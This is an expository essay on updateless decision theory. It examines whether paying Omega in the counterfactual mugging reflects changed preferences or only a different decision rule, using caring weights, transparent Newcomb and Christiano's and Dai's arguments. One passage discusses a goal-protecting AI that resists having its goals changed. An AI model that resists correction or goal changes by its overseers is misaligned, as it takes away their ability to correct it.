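# Whether updateless policy selection is a disguised change of preferences

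## The updateless agent and the question about its preferences

Updateless decision theory is a theory of rational choice developed on the forum LessWrong from 2009 onwards. An agent that follows it plans a response to every observation it might make, using the probabilities it held before making any of them, and then carries out that plan whatever it sees. Such an agent usually behaves like anybody who learns from evidence, but in a few cases it hands over money it could have kept, for the sake of a prize it already knows it will not get. Some writers think the agent has ordinary goals and an odd way of pursuing them, while others think its goals are odd and that it must care about what happens to versions of itself in situations that never came about.

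A possible world is one complete way things might be, and an agent's *prior* is the probabilities it gives to possible worlds before it observes anything. Its *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how good the agent considers it. The *expected utility* of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For convenience, utility here is simply dollars, so a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of $50 has an expected utility of 5.

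An *updating agent* learns from observations in the standard way. It rules out the worlds that don't fit what it observed, rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, and then chooses. For example, if it thinks all six faces of a die are equally likely and learns that the roll was even, it rules out the three odd faces and gives each even face a probability of one third.

An agent that updates on its observations chooses an act, which is something to do now. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what to do after each possible observation, such as "take the umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it if the sky is clear". With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies. Choosing the best policy at the start usually leads to the same behaviour as choosing the best act after each observation. The two methods can lead to different behaviour when someone else's behaviour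 depends on what the agent would do after an observation it may never make.

### The counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagined Omega, a being that never lies and can predict what people would do even in situations that do not arise. Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid the $100 on tails. You first hear of the arrangement when Omega appears, explains it, and tells you that the coin landed tails.

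| Policy | Heads | Tails | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Judged from before the toss, paying is the better policy. But after the coin lands tails, an updating agent assigns probability zero to heads, so it values paying at 0 × $10,000 − 1 × $100 = −$100 and refusing at $0. It therefore refuses, even if it trusts Omega's honesty and skill. It can also agree that people who pay would have received $10,000 had the coin landed heads, but that fact has no weight in its calculation.

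Nesov excluded the easy reasons to pay. You get no advance notice. If you did, you could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if you turned Omega down, and then even an updating agent would pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. He also asked readers to assume that the coin gives the same result in almost every branch of a many-worlds universe, so the payer cannot take comfort in a real twin somewhere who is collecting the money.

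Omega, on the other hand, need not be a perfect predictor. Suppose it predicts correctly with probability q whichever policy you have. The paying policy is then worth 0.5 × 10,000q − 50 and the refusing policy 0.5 × 10,000(1 − q), so paying is better whenever q exceeds 0.505, which is only slightly above chance.

The prior matters much more. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only if 4,950(1 − p) exceeds 10,000p, so p must be below about one third. An updateless agent therefore pays when its prior makes payers better off on average, not because it is generally inclined to give money to strange beings.

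The puzzle does not need a superhuman predictor, only someone good at reasoning about the agent. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant describe a card game that they treat as equivalent. Alice draws a high or low card at random and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that the card is high. Alice loses p² dollars, and Bob does best by stating his true belief. If Alice draws a low card, she would do better in that game by showing it, because Bob would answer zero and she would lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws one. She loses an average of 50 cents a game this way, compared with 25 cents if she always hides her card. So when she hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to reduce her loss in a case that did not occur, the one where she drew a high card.

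### The updateless rule

Nearly five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a way of choosing that pays in Nesov's problem. The theory got its name later, according to *Timeline of decision theory*. Dai asked the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, which receives all the AI's memories and sensory data as input and must return an output. He treated the world as a program that runs this algorithm as one of its parts, possibly in several places. Choosing an output then determines how every such program runs.

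His version of the mugging swaps heads and tails and starts the AI with a balance of $100. If the algorithm would pay, the balance ends at $0 in the world where Omega asks and $10,100 in the other, for an average of $5,050. If it would refuse, the balance is $100 in both. The difference is $4,950, the same as Nesov's figure. The algorithm never sets the probability of a world to zero. It identifies the worlds that its output affects, including the one where Omega pays out.

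Despite the name, an updateless agent can respond to evidence, as an example from Dai shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and before each draw the AI must state the probability that the next ball is red. Its answers are scored with a logarithmic rule that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the best average score is to answer with the share of red balls left, which is 5/10 at first and 4/9 if the first ball drawn is red. An agent that picks its policy in advance gives the same answers as an updating agent, because responding to evidence is part of the best policy.

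In a simplified notation close to the one Fallenstein uses in *SUDT*, a toy version of the theory, write P(w) for the prior probability of world w, U for the utility function, and o(w, π) for the outcome of following policy π in world w. The updateless agent picks the policy π* that maximises

Σ_w P(w) · U(o(w, π))

and on observing x it does whatever π* prescribes for x. An updating agent that observes x picks instead the act a that maximises

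Σ_w P(w | x) · U(o(w, a))

where P(w | x) is the probability of w after dropping the worlds that do not fit x.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that an agent needs both of the changes between these formulas to act as it would ideally have bound itself to act. An agent that selects a whole policy, but only after conditioning on tails, no longer counts the heads world in its sum, so it refuses to pay Omega. An agent that keeps its prior but selects one act at a time is following Dai's original rule. McAllister's *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* sets out that rule next to the repaired version, UDT1.1, which ranks whole mappings from inputs to outputs. An example in *Updateless Decision Theory*, by abramdemski and JoshuaFox, shows why the repair was needed. You see a coin and choose $10 or $20, and you get nothing if a simulation of you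 that saw the other face would have chosen differently. An agent that selects one act at a time may take the $10 because it expects its counterpart to do so, whereas an agent that compares policies sees that taking the $20 either way is best.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives a simple general argument for choosing policies. One available policy is to do whatever an updating agent would do, so an agent that chooses policies can always imitate an updating agent, but an updating agent cannot always imitate it. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier in 1994 and note a similar proposal by Christopher Meacham in 2010. However, the argument scores both agents by the prior, and someone who has just seen tails may fairly ask why that is still the right standard. The argument is also limited because, as Demski and Garrabrant point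 out, the earlier self must be able to foresee every situation that could arise, and a realistic agent sometimes thinks of possibilities it had never considered.

Three rival theories will come up again. An agent that follows *causal decision theory* picks the act with the best effects, holding fixed everything the act cannot cause. One that follows *evidential decision theory* picks the act it would be happiest to learn it had performed. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) introduced the theory of the same name, in which the agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and picks the output with the best results across every place that function is computed, including inside a predictor's model of the agent.

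Causal and evidential agents, in their standard forms, update first and so refuse Omega. The functional agent is much closer to the updateless one. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it also ranks policies in their preferred formalisation, and the remaining difference is in how to work out what would follow from a different output. They alter a graph of dependencies, while Dai, according to abramdemski and JoshuaFox, leans towards evidential-style conditioning.

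A *dependence link*, which is a non-causal connection, ties the agent's act to Omega's prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both compute 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one knows what the other will show. Accepting such links does not by itself settle what to do in the mugging, since an updating agent can accept them and still give the heads world no weight.

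Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay, but abramdemski and JoshuaFox observe that these agents would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked early enough, which for the causal agent means before Omega has examined it. The agents therefore lack *dynamic consistency*, the property of still wanting, when the time comes, to carry out the plan one judged best at the start. However, an agent that suspects it may be the simulation Omega is running can update and still pay, since its payment might be what earns the $10,000.

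### Odd preferences or an odd rule

Both formulas above use the same U, so at face value the two agents want the same things and differ in how they choose. James Joyce, a leading defender of causal decision theory, took this view of its dispute with evidential decision theory, writing that decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value". Yudkowsky and Soares extend his remark to their own theory.

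Soares and Fallenstein go further with an agent that will face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Before the copying, a causal agent would rewire itself to cooperate, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. After the copying, it sees no reason to, because its rewiring no longer causes the copy's. They maintain that its preferences stayed the same throughout, while its "optimization target" drifted. They use this term for preferences combined with a method of working out what would happen under each option.

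But nobody observes a utility function directly. We attribute one to an agent partly based on its choices, and the same choices may fit more than one utility function. A commenter on *SUDT* gave the example of an agent who doesn't care what happens in worlds he knows he isn't in. He can follow the updateless rule exactly and still refuse Omega's request. Fallenstein granted that in the mugging such a utility function gives exactly the same result as updating, but denied that this is true in every problem.

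If refusal can come from narrow caring under an updateless rule, then payment can presumably come from wide caring under an ordinary updating rule, and a short calculation confirms this. One response is that the two descriptions of the payer are equivalent, so neither is truer than the other. Others think the payer's preferences have changed, because someone who gives up $100 for the sake of a *counterfactual self*, the agent as it would have been had the coin landed heads, cares about something that most people do not. Still others think the refuser's preferences have changed, because the refuser valued both branches of the toss until the coin landed and then stopped caring about one of them. Philosophers who write on resolute choice, the practice of carrying out an earlier plan because one adopted it, have had a similar argument.

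The answer matters for an agent that protects its goals. Soares and Fallenstein argue that intelligent systems have reason to get better at achieving their current goals, and would not change those goals by default. A money-maximiser has a motive to resist being turned into something that wants paper clips, since its future self would then stop making money. If it thinks ahead about beings like Omega, it also has a motive to adopt the paying policy, which is worth $4,950 more to it than refusing. These motives are compatible if adopting the policy is only a *commitment*, an earlier step that fixes a later act without changing what the agent values. But if it is *preference rewriting*, the deliberate replacement of one's own utility function by another, then the agent has made the kind of change it was guarding against in order to make more money. Someone who relies on an agent's resistance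 to changes of goal would need to know which of the two to expect, and could not find out by watching it hand over $100.

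## How an updateless choice can be rewritten as an updating agent's choice

An updating agent that has seen tails might still pay Omega if it wanted its counterfactual self to have the $10,000. A few lines of algebra show how strongly it would have to want this to choose exactly as the updateless agent does.

### The caring weights

Write U(w, π) as shorthand for U(o(w, π)), and call the sum that the updateless agent maximises V(π):

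V(π) = Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

An observation x fits some worlds and rules out the rest, so the sum splits into two parts. Let P(x) be the prior probability of the observation, which is the total of P(w) over the worlds that fit it. Dividing V by P(x) gives

V(π) / P(x) = Σ_{w fits x} P(w | x) · U(w, π) + Σ_{w ruled out by x} [P(w) / P(x)] · U(w, π)

P(w | x) appears in the first sum because an updating agent rescales the probability of a surviving world by dividing it by P(x). That sum is the ordinary expected utility of an updating agent that has seen x. The second sum covers worlds that the agent now knows are not actual, and it counts each of them with a caring weight of

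c(w) = P(w) / P(x)

Dividing every policy's score by the same positive number doesn't change their ranking. So an updating agent that gives the excluded worlds these caring weights ranks policies the same way the updateless agent does.

In the mugging, heads and tails each had a prior probability of 0.5, so the heads world gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1. After tails, the paying policy scores −100 + 1 × 10,000 = 9,900 and the refusing policy scores 0. The 9,900 is the earlier figure of 4,950 divided by 0.5.

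The result depends on three conditions. P(x) must be above zero, because the rewriting divides by it. The agent must continue to compare whole policies, because an agent that compared single acts would still fail on coordination problems such as the coin with the $10 and $20 prizes. Its preferences about one world must also not depend on what happens in another.

A caring weight of 1 means that the agent values a dollar for its counterfactual self as much as a dollar in its own pocket. Nesov's example barely tests this because the prize is so large. The agent pays whenever 10,000c exceeds 100, which is true of any weight above 0.01. To measure the weight, you would have to lower the prize until the agent refused. An agent that pays for a prize of $101 but not for one of $99 has a weight of about 1, while one that refuses once the prize falls below $200 has a weight of one half.

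Commenters on *Counterfactual Mugging* soon noticed what equal weights imply when the stakes go up. One imagined that, had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have filled ten regions the size of the visible universe with whatever humanity would most want, and that it now asks you to blow up our own. An agent with equal weights agrees and, according to the commenter, should be glad that Omega offered.

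### How the weights grow

Since P(x) falls as the agent learns more, the caring weights rise. Suppose the agent watches twenty fair coin flips. It has seen one of 1,048,576 possible sequences, all equally likely beforehand. Each of the others now has a caring weight of 1, so together they weigh 1,048,575 times as much as the actual world.

Now suppose a being as reliable as Omega tells the agent that after any other sequence it would have given the agent one cent, provided it predicted that the agent would hand over $10,000 after this one. The agent with the caring weights scores paying at −10,000 + 0.01 × 1,048,575 = 485.75, so it hands over the $10,000. Before the flips this was a sensible bet, with a nearly certain gain of one cent, a one-in-a-million risk of losing $10,000, and an average value of about a twentieth of a cent. After the flips, the agent is giving up $10,000 for about a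 million separate cents, each in a different sequence that did not occur.

The weight on a group of worlds also grows while the agent learns nothing new about them. If the first flip lands tails, the sequences that begin with heads have a combined weight of 1. After nineteen more flips, their combined weight is 524,288, even though the agent had already ruled them out after the first flip. This happens because an updating agent doubles the probability of each sequence that is still possible after each fair flip, so the weights on the excluded sequences must also double to keep the proportions the same.

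An agent that kept its caring weights fixed would abandon its own plans. Suppose the coin will be flipped twice, and Omega offers $150 after two heads to anybody who would pay $100 after two tails. Once the first flip lands tails, the agent gives two tails a probability of one half and the two-heads world a caring weight of 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. Its plan to pay is worth −50 + 75 = 25, so it approves. If the second flip also lands tails, the weight on the two-heads world should rise to 1, which makes paying worth −100 + 150 = 50. If the agent keeps the old weight of 0.5, paying is worth −100 + 75 = −25, and it drops the plan it approved one flip earlier. The updating agent therefore stays dynamically consistent because its weights grow.

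This can look strange, as if the agent cared more and more about situations that never came about. McAllister's *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010) describes what he calls the intermediate view, which makes it look less strange. On this view, the agent believes that only one world is actual but goes on caring about all the others, by an amount that never changes. This fits the algebra, because each world keeps its prior weight P(w) in V forever. An excluded world's caring weight grows only because it is relative to the surviving worlds, whose total weight an updating agent resets to one after each observation. The reset increases the updating agent's concern for the surviving worlds, and the caring weights make up for that increase.

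A surprising observation can give the excluded worlds a large weight. In the version of the mugging that Fallenstein prefers in *SUDT*, the coin had one chance in a thousand of landing as it did, so the excluded world has a weight of 999. The excluded worlds can even be impossible. A commenter on *UDT agents as deontologists* pointed out that an updateless agent keeps counting worlds where some distant digit of pi has a different value after it has learned the digit. If its prior gave each of the ten digits an equal chance, the agent ends up with a total weight of 9 on worlds that contradict mathematics.

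In everyday life these enormous weights make no difference. Dai noted in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that the algorithm can safely ignore a world in which it never receives the present input and which does not depend on its output. However large its weight, such a world adds the same amount to the scores of policies that differ only in their response to x. *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), by the LessWrong writer AlephNeil, makes a related point about games. If a game contains only the player's own moves and chance events, and the player forgets nothing, then updating and working backwards from the end solves it. The excluded worlds affect choices when something in them depends on what the agent would do here.

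### Moving the prior into the utility function

It is awkward for a utility function to need new numbers after each observation. There is another way to do the translation that uses one function and never changes it. Give the agent a new utility function U*, which assigns to every world the prior expected utility of the policy the agent follows:

U*(w, π) = V(π) for every world w

When the agent updates on x and calculates the expected value of U*, it gets

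Σ_w P(w | x) · U*(w, π) = V(π) · Σ_w P(w | x) = V(π)

because the updated probabilities add up to one. In the mugging, paying is worth 4,950 to this agent whether the coin landed heads or tails, and refusing is worth 0 either way. Having seen tails, it is certain of tails, and it pays because 4,950 is more than 0.

This whole-prior agent can also handle preferences that caring weights cannot. Dai allowed for utility functions on complete lists of what happens in every world, so what the agent wants in one world may depend on what it gets in another. Suppose a fair coin is tossed and the agent has three policies: one pays $4 on heads and nothing on tails, another pays $4 on tails and nothing on heads, and the last pays $2 either way. An agent that wants its worst-off self to do as well as possible chooses the $2. No caring weights will reproduce this choice. If heads has weight a and tails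 has weight b, the policies score 4a, 4b and 2a + 2b, and the last score cannot beat both of the others because it is their average. But if V is the smaller of the two amounts and U* equals V in every world, the whole-prior agent will choose correctly after any observation.

The drawback of this flexibility is that the agent's beliefs no longer affect its choices. It would pay Omega even if it wrongly believed that the coin had landed heads, or had no opinion. It still responds to observations, because its policy has an entry for each of them, but in Dai's urn it would answer 4/9 after one red ball even if it thought that all the remaining balls were white. A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* describes a similar procedure, in which the algorithm returns the entry that its creator, given enough time and computing power, would have put next to the present input in a giant lookup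 table.

McAllister's preferred reading makes the updateless agent similar to the whole-prior agent. He observes that the builder fixes both the utility function and the probabilities when writing the agent's source code. From then on, the agent no longer uses the probabilities to judge what is likely, and they are merely part of a fixed function that evaluates acts. On this reading, the agent cares only whether its act in the actual world is right, in the sense of scoring highest on the function. He calls it a deontologist, someone who judges acts by a rule instead of by their consequences.

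He also concludes that nobody can truly mug such an agent. It loses $100, but it values doing the right thing and has done it. If Omega asked for utility instead of dollars, the agent could not hand any over, because whatever it chose would maximise its utility. The same holds for U*, under which the agent is better off by 4,950 in the world where it is $100 poorer. One commenter replied that this makes the decision correct by definition, and asked what the point was.

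### Why caring is not enough

Both translations rely on the fact that the heads world contains $10,000 if the agent's policy is to pay, which is not a fact about the agent's preferences. An agent that counts only the causal effects of its acts does not treat that money as a result of paying. Nesov stipulated that nothing else in reality will change as a result of what the agent does, and Omega's prediction in the heads world is not an effect of a payment in the tails world. The causal agent therefore treats the amount its counterfactual self receives as a fixed number K, which may be 0 or 10,000. With a caring weight of c, paying is worth −100 + cK and refusing is worth cK, so the agent prefers refusing by $100 however large c is, even at 1,048,575.

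To get payment out of caring, the agent also needs the dependence link. Let d be the difference that paying makes to the probability of a payout in the heads world, when the agent reasons with the link. Paying is then better if

c × d × 10,000 > 100

d is zero for a causal agent, and c is zero for an ordinary updating agent. Either zero makes the agent refuse, however large the other value is. If Omega predicts correctly with probability q, then d is 2q − 1, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier threshold of 0.505 for q.

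A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* offered a more everyday case. Publisher's Clearinghouse is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and comes to your door with the last two. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he would like his $100 back. The odds and sums are the same as in Nesov's problem, and you might well care about the world where the ticket won. But another commenter pointed out that Bob's passing on the winnings does not seem to depend on your repaying him for a loss. It's unclear whether he would have passed them on only if you were the sort of person to repay him. If he would have done so anyway, caring about that world gives you no reason to pay, and you would have to repay him out of friendship or fairness.

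The source of the link between the agent's choice and Omega's prediction is unsettled. Dai's AI has to judge that choosing to pay makes a prediction of payment sufficiently more likely, and Dai leaves this judgement to a "mathematical intuition" module that he does not specify. AlephNeil goes further and treats Omega's prediction as if it were another move by the player, made with the same information, because he sees no difference in principle between a person and an automaton that functions identically.

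Soares and Fallenstein call the suppositions involved counterpossibles, meaning counterfactuals about something logically impossible, and describe two attempts to formalise reasoning with them, one using graphical models and the other using proof search. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares ask the agent to suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have, but do not explain how to work out what would then be probable. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this as the main open question for their theory. Schwarz also does not see why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who pays, and whether it is that kind of agent is a fact that could have been otherwise.

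A link is easier to establish between copies of an agent. In Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory*, a technical report on agents who may share a world with others like them, the link is each agent's belief that its decision and the others' go together. He calls such beliefs self-confirming because they are true if the agents hold them. Believing that Omega's prediction is accurate does not make it accurate, so in the mugging the link has to rest on Omega's skill.

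The whole-prior agent seems not to need a link between its act and Omega's prediction, but only because whoever calculated V(pay) = 4,950 already used that link. Once the number is in the utility function, even a causal agent will pay without considering Omega, because paying causes it to follow the paying policy, which it values at 4,950. But this agent now values paying itself, and no longer values the $10,000 that its counterfactual self would receive.

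### Whether any behaviour would fit

This last construction is so easy that there is reason to be suspicious of it. Another commenter on *UDT agents as deontologists* gave the example of an agent that always takes the first option it hears. That agent perfectly maximises expected utility if you assign a utility of 1 to taking the first option and 0 to everything else. The same trick works for any rule that says what to do after each observation. The commenter added that such an agent might have humanlike reactions and be delighted when its habit happened to win it a million dollars. If so, the utility function that fits its choices leaves out what it enjoys.

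Others made the same complaint about McAllister's deontologist. One wrote that any possible agent could be interpreted that way, and another that McAllister had put the whole agent in an opaque box and labelled it as approved. McAllister compares his proposal to Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps make sense of its behaviour. He says that he is offering a way to understand the agent's thinking, not claiming that anything is wrong with the theory. This is a fair defence of a way of imagining the agent, but in making it he concedes that an interpretation's fit with the agent's behaviour is not, by itself, evidence of what the agent values.

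Expected utility theory had this problem long before cases involving Omega were proposed. Schwarz, discussing Baccelli and Mongin's work on redescribing outcomes, lists several alleged counterexamples to the theory, including Amartya Sen's polite agent who prefers the second-largest slice of cake. Offered a large, a medium and a small slice, she takes the medium one. If somebody else takes the large slice first, she takes the small one. If the outcomes are just sizes of cake, she prefers medium to small and also small to medium. If the outcomes also include whether she took the biggest slice on the plate, her preferences are consistent. This seems to be the right description of a polite guest, but a theorist who may redescribe outcomes without limit can make the theory fit any behaviour.

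The utility function in the translation must meet some constraints to represent what the agent wants. It should be the same function in every problem, because otherwise we could invent a new preference for each one. It should measure how good outcomes are regardless of how likely they once seemed, because otherwise it would mix the agent's beliefs with its preferences. It should also stay the same as evidence comes in. Someone who learns that a restaurant has closed will stop planning to eat there, but we would not normally say that the news changed how much they like the food.

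It helps to test the two translations alongside a simpler fixed-weight agent, which always values a dollar for a counterfactual self at fifty cents.

| Updating agent | One function for all problems | No reference to the prior | No rescaling with evidence | Always matches the updateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With caring weights P(w)/P(x) | One recipe, but new numbers after each observation | No | No | Yes, if preferences are independent across worlds |
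| With the whole-prior function U* | Yes, if one prior covers all problems | No | Yes | Yes |
| With a fixed weight of 0.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The caring-weight agent does better on the first test than the table might suggest. U and P fix the weights, leaving nothing to tune, and the same recipe works outside the mugging. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, Alice holds a low card, and the excluded world where she drew a high one has a weight of 1. If she hides every card, she loses 25 cents in each world, for a score of −0.50. If she shows low cards, she loses nothing here and a dollar in the other world, for a score of −1. She therefore hides the card, as the updateless Alice does. But the recipe needs the prior at each step, so an agent that had forgotten how likely it once thought its evidence was could not work out the weights.

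The whole-prior function passes the test on rescaling because the prior is permanently built into it. This means that people who differ only in their priors count as having different values. Suppose two people want only money, but one thinks there is a 10% chance of meeting No-mega, who rewards those who would refuse Omega, and the other thinks the chance is 50%. The first has a policy of paying Omega and the second has a policy of refusing. We would normally call this a difference of opinion, which evidence about Omega or No-mega could resolve. Translated into U*, it is a difference in values that no such evidence could resolve, because U* does not respond to evidence. It is disputed, however, whether the weights in an updateless agent's prior are opinions at all.

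The fixed-weight agent satisfies all three constraints, and it pays Omega too, since −100 + 0.5 × 10,000 is 4,900. It is also what most people would picture if told that someone cares about his counterfactual selves. But it does not always behave like an updateless agent. In every mugging, it pays only if the prize is above $200, whatever the odds of the coin, and it can abandon its plans as evidence comes in, like the agent that kept its old weight in the two-flip example.

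The exact translations are therefore exact only because of what they take from the updateless formula. Still, the caring-weight version rules out some behavior. If an agent's utility is in dollars, it thinks the coin is fair and it trusts Omega completely, the formula implies that it will pay $100 for any prize above $100. If it turns down a prize of $150, its caring weight is below two thirds and it is not updateless, even though it would have paid in Nesov's original problem.

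## The reverse claim: updating is what changes preferences

With caring weights, one takes an updating agent as the baseline and adds concern for excluded worlds until the agent pays Omega. By the same algebra, an updateless agent that gave no weight to the worlds its observations rule out would choose as an updating agent does. So one could equally say that the payer's preferences stayed the same and the refuser's changed when the coin landed.

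Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended this second description in a 2022 post on decision theory and dynamic inconsistency. He thinks the right choice in such problems is hard to see more because people are unclear about what they want than because they are unclear about how to choose. He starts with a case in which preferences clearly change.

### The creature, the bell and the two cities

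A creature pursues its goals sensibly on any given day, but its goals change completely every midnight. On Monday it tries to create art and beauty, on Tuesday joy and happiness, and on Wednesday something else. On Tuesday it has no special reason to continue Monday's projects. On Monday, however, it would like to prevent the change, because it knows that an agent with other aims is about to replace it. Christiano considers it a matter of wording whether this is one agent or a series of them.

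Nobody would call the creature irrational on Tuesday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, inconsistency may be inevitable for someone so fragmented over time that no large-scale concern lasts. People face a milder version when they expect a decision, such as whether to adopt a child, to change their values. *Choosing for changing selves I* argues that people in this position should not treat themselves as a single unified person who both makes the decision and lives with it.

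Christiano then uses himself as an example. At 7 a.m. he thinks there is a 50% chance that a bell will ring at 8, and he has no preference between stubbing his toe in the world where it rings and stubbing it in the world where it doesn't. At 8:01, having heard the bell, he would much prefer that his counterpart in the silent world stub his toe, so his ranking of the same two outcomes has changed.

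Christiano alters the example to answer the obvious reply that he always cared about what happens to Paul and has simply learned which Paul is real. In the new version, a machine duplicates him at 7 a.m. and sends the copies to two cities, only one of which has a bell that will ring at 8. Until then, neither copy knows which city he is in or cares which of them stubs a toe. Once one of them hears the bell, he would rather the other man be the one to stub a toe. Both men exist, so he can't have learned that only one of them is real.

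One objection is that the original always cared about himself and was unsure which copy he was. Christiano answers that before the copying, the original knows there will be two of him and cares about both, and by 8:01 each successor cares mainly about one. A determined opponent can still claim that the original cared all along about whichever copy he was going to become. Christiano doubts there is any fact about which copy that would be, and he thinks the dispute is then verbal. We can say either that the original's preferences change, or that he has fixed preferences about "the real me" and the meaning of that phrase changes.

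Such preferences are *indexical*. They refer to "me", "here" or "now", so what they favour depends on who and where the agent is. Christiano thinks that he and many other people have these preferences, but that reason doesn't require them. A different mind might care about all creatures equally.

Suppose instead that Paul is altruistic and wants money only to improve the world. In the two cities he would give up $1 so that his counterpart could have $2, whether or not he had heard the bell, because his counterpart can spend the money just as well. With one city and one Paul, the answer is less clear, because after hearing the bell he may no longer care about the people in the world where it stayed silent. Intuitions differ, and for some people it matters whether the bell rang by chance or by logical necessity. Christiano thinks a mind could reasonably work either way.

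### Transparent Newcomb

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a closed box only if it expects you to leave a second, smaller prize alone. In the transparent version, you can see into both boxes. The small box always holds $1,000. The big box holds $10,000 if the predictor expected that you would never take the small box, whatever you saw in the big one. Otherwise it is empty. Suppose the prediction is correct 99% of the time.

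| Policy | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| Never take the small box | 0.99 × 10,000 = $9,900 |
| Always take it | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 11,000 = $1,100 |
| Take it only if the big box is empty | 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 10,000 = $1,090 |
| Take it only if the big box is full | 0.01 × 11,000 = $110 |

The updateless agent never takes the small box. Causal and evidential agents that have looked inside the big box always take the small one, because they know what the big box holds and the small one adds $1,000.

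Christiano compares a human who sees an empty big box to the creature at midnight. Before looking, the human cared about all possible versions of themselves in proportion to their probability. On seeing the empty box, they stop caring about the versions who see a full one. Taking the $1,000 then serves their current preferences, though it is a disaster by the preferences they had a minute earlier.

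The conflict is starkest if the predictor runs detailed simulations, because there are then three copies of the human: a simulated one who sees a full box, a simulated one who sees an empty box, and the one outside. A selfish copy looking at an empty box can't tell whether it is simulated. If it leaves the $1,000, only someone outside can gain, and it no longer cares about that person, so it takes the money. An altruist might leave the $1,000, reasoning that this will probably get a real person $10,000. One commenter objected that the altruist also needs a view on why anyone is simulating it, because the predictor might be preparing the opposite game, in which only people who take the $1,000 get the $10,000.

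Another commenter pointed out that the human who leaves the small box does not make the versions who see a full box any richer, since those versions get $10,000 anyway if they leave the small box. The sacrifice only makes it more likely that such a version exists. In the mugging, the coin fixes how likely each version is, and Omega's prediction affects only the money. So concern for other versions explains leaving the small box only if it includes concern for which versions come about, and a person could care how their other selves fare without caring about that.

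Christiano concludes that most behaviour people call updateless is really consistency of preferences, especially continuing to care about worlds that one's observations have ruled out. His indexical preferences are not stable in this way, but his altruistic ones roughly are, partly because he is unsure whether ours is the real world or one that somebody elsewhere is imagining. Someone who took this uncertainty to its limit would never fully update on anything. If they also had no indexical preferences, causal, evidential and updateless decision theories would all imply the same choices for them.

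He is sympathetic to the updateless rule, but he doesn't think a selfish person must leave the $1,000 just because they would earlier have wanted to bind themselves to leave it. That wish shows only that they foresaw a change in their preferences. The creature on Monday also wants to bind itself, but that gives it no reason to make art on Tuesday.

His reading does explain why a sensible person would want to overrule a later self who knows more. That wish is strange if the two selves want the same things, but if the later self has dropped some of the earlier one's concerns, it is no stranger than the creature's wish to stop midnight from coming.

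### Paying not to look

An evidential agent can do better in transparent Newcomb by not looking at the big box. If it doesn't look, it treats leaving the small box as evidence that the big one is full. It therefore leaves the small box and averages $9,900, provided the predictor foresaw that it wouldn't look. If it looks, it averages $1,100, so it should be willing to pay up to $8,800 for a blindfold.

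Free information normally can't hurt an agent on average, because the agent can look and then do whatever it would have done without looking. That argument fails here because the evidential agent won't act as it would have without looking, and because the predictor has filled the box according to what the agent would do after looking.

Paying to stay ignorant sounds foolish, and philosophers have long criticised evidential decision theory for recommending this kind of behaviour. In 1981 David Lewis complained that the theory "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein (2023), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis about the theory but think Newcomb's problem does not show that he was right, since rival theories such as functional decision theory reach the same verdict there.

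On Christiano's reading, the agent in the blindfold is protecting its preferences from an event that would change them. The creature would do the same if it could, but it can't stop midnight from coming. The human can, because information is what changes the human's preferences, and a human can refuse to look. A causal agent gains nothing from a blindfold, because it would take the small box even without looking, so it has to bind itself in advance.

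### Dai's selfish agents

Wei Dai had described an agent whose concern shrinks as it learns eleven years earlier, in *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011). He wanted to know how somebody could design a selfish agent, and found three ways:

- A perception agent scores its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its future inputs and acts to get the best ones.
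- A fixed agent has an unchanging utility function over whole worlds. Its builder includes a description of the agent detailed enough to single it out.
- A narrowing agent starts out caring about everyone. Each time it makes an observation, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same one.

Suppose the narrowing agent is one of eight people who each flip a coin three times and between them get all eight possible sequences. It cares about all eight people at first, four after its first flip, two after its second, and only itself after its third. No one has given it a description of itself, and its selfishness comes entirely from what it has seen. Dropping people in this way leads to the same choices as updating, but only under certain conditions.

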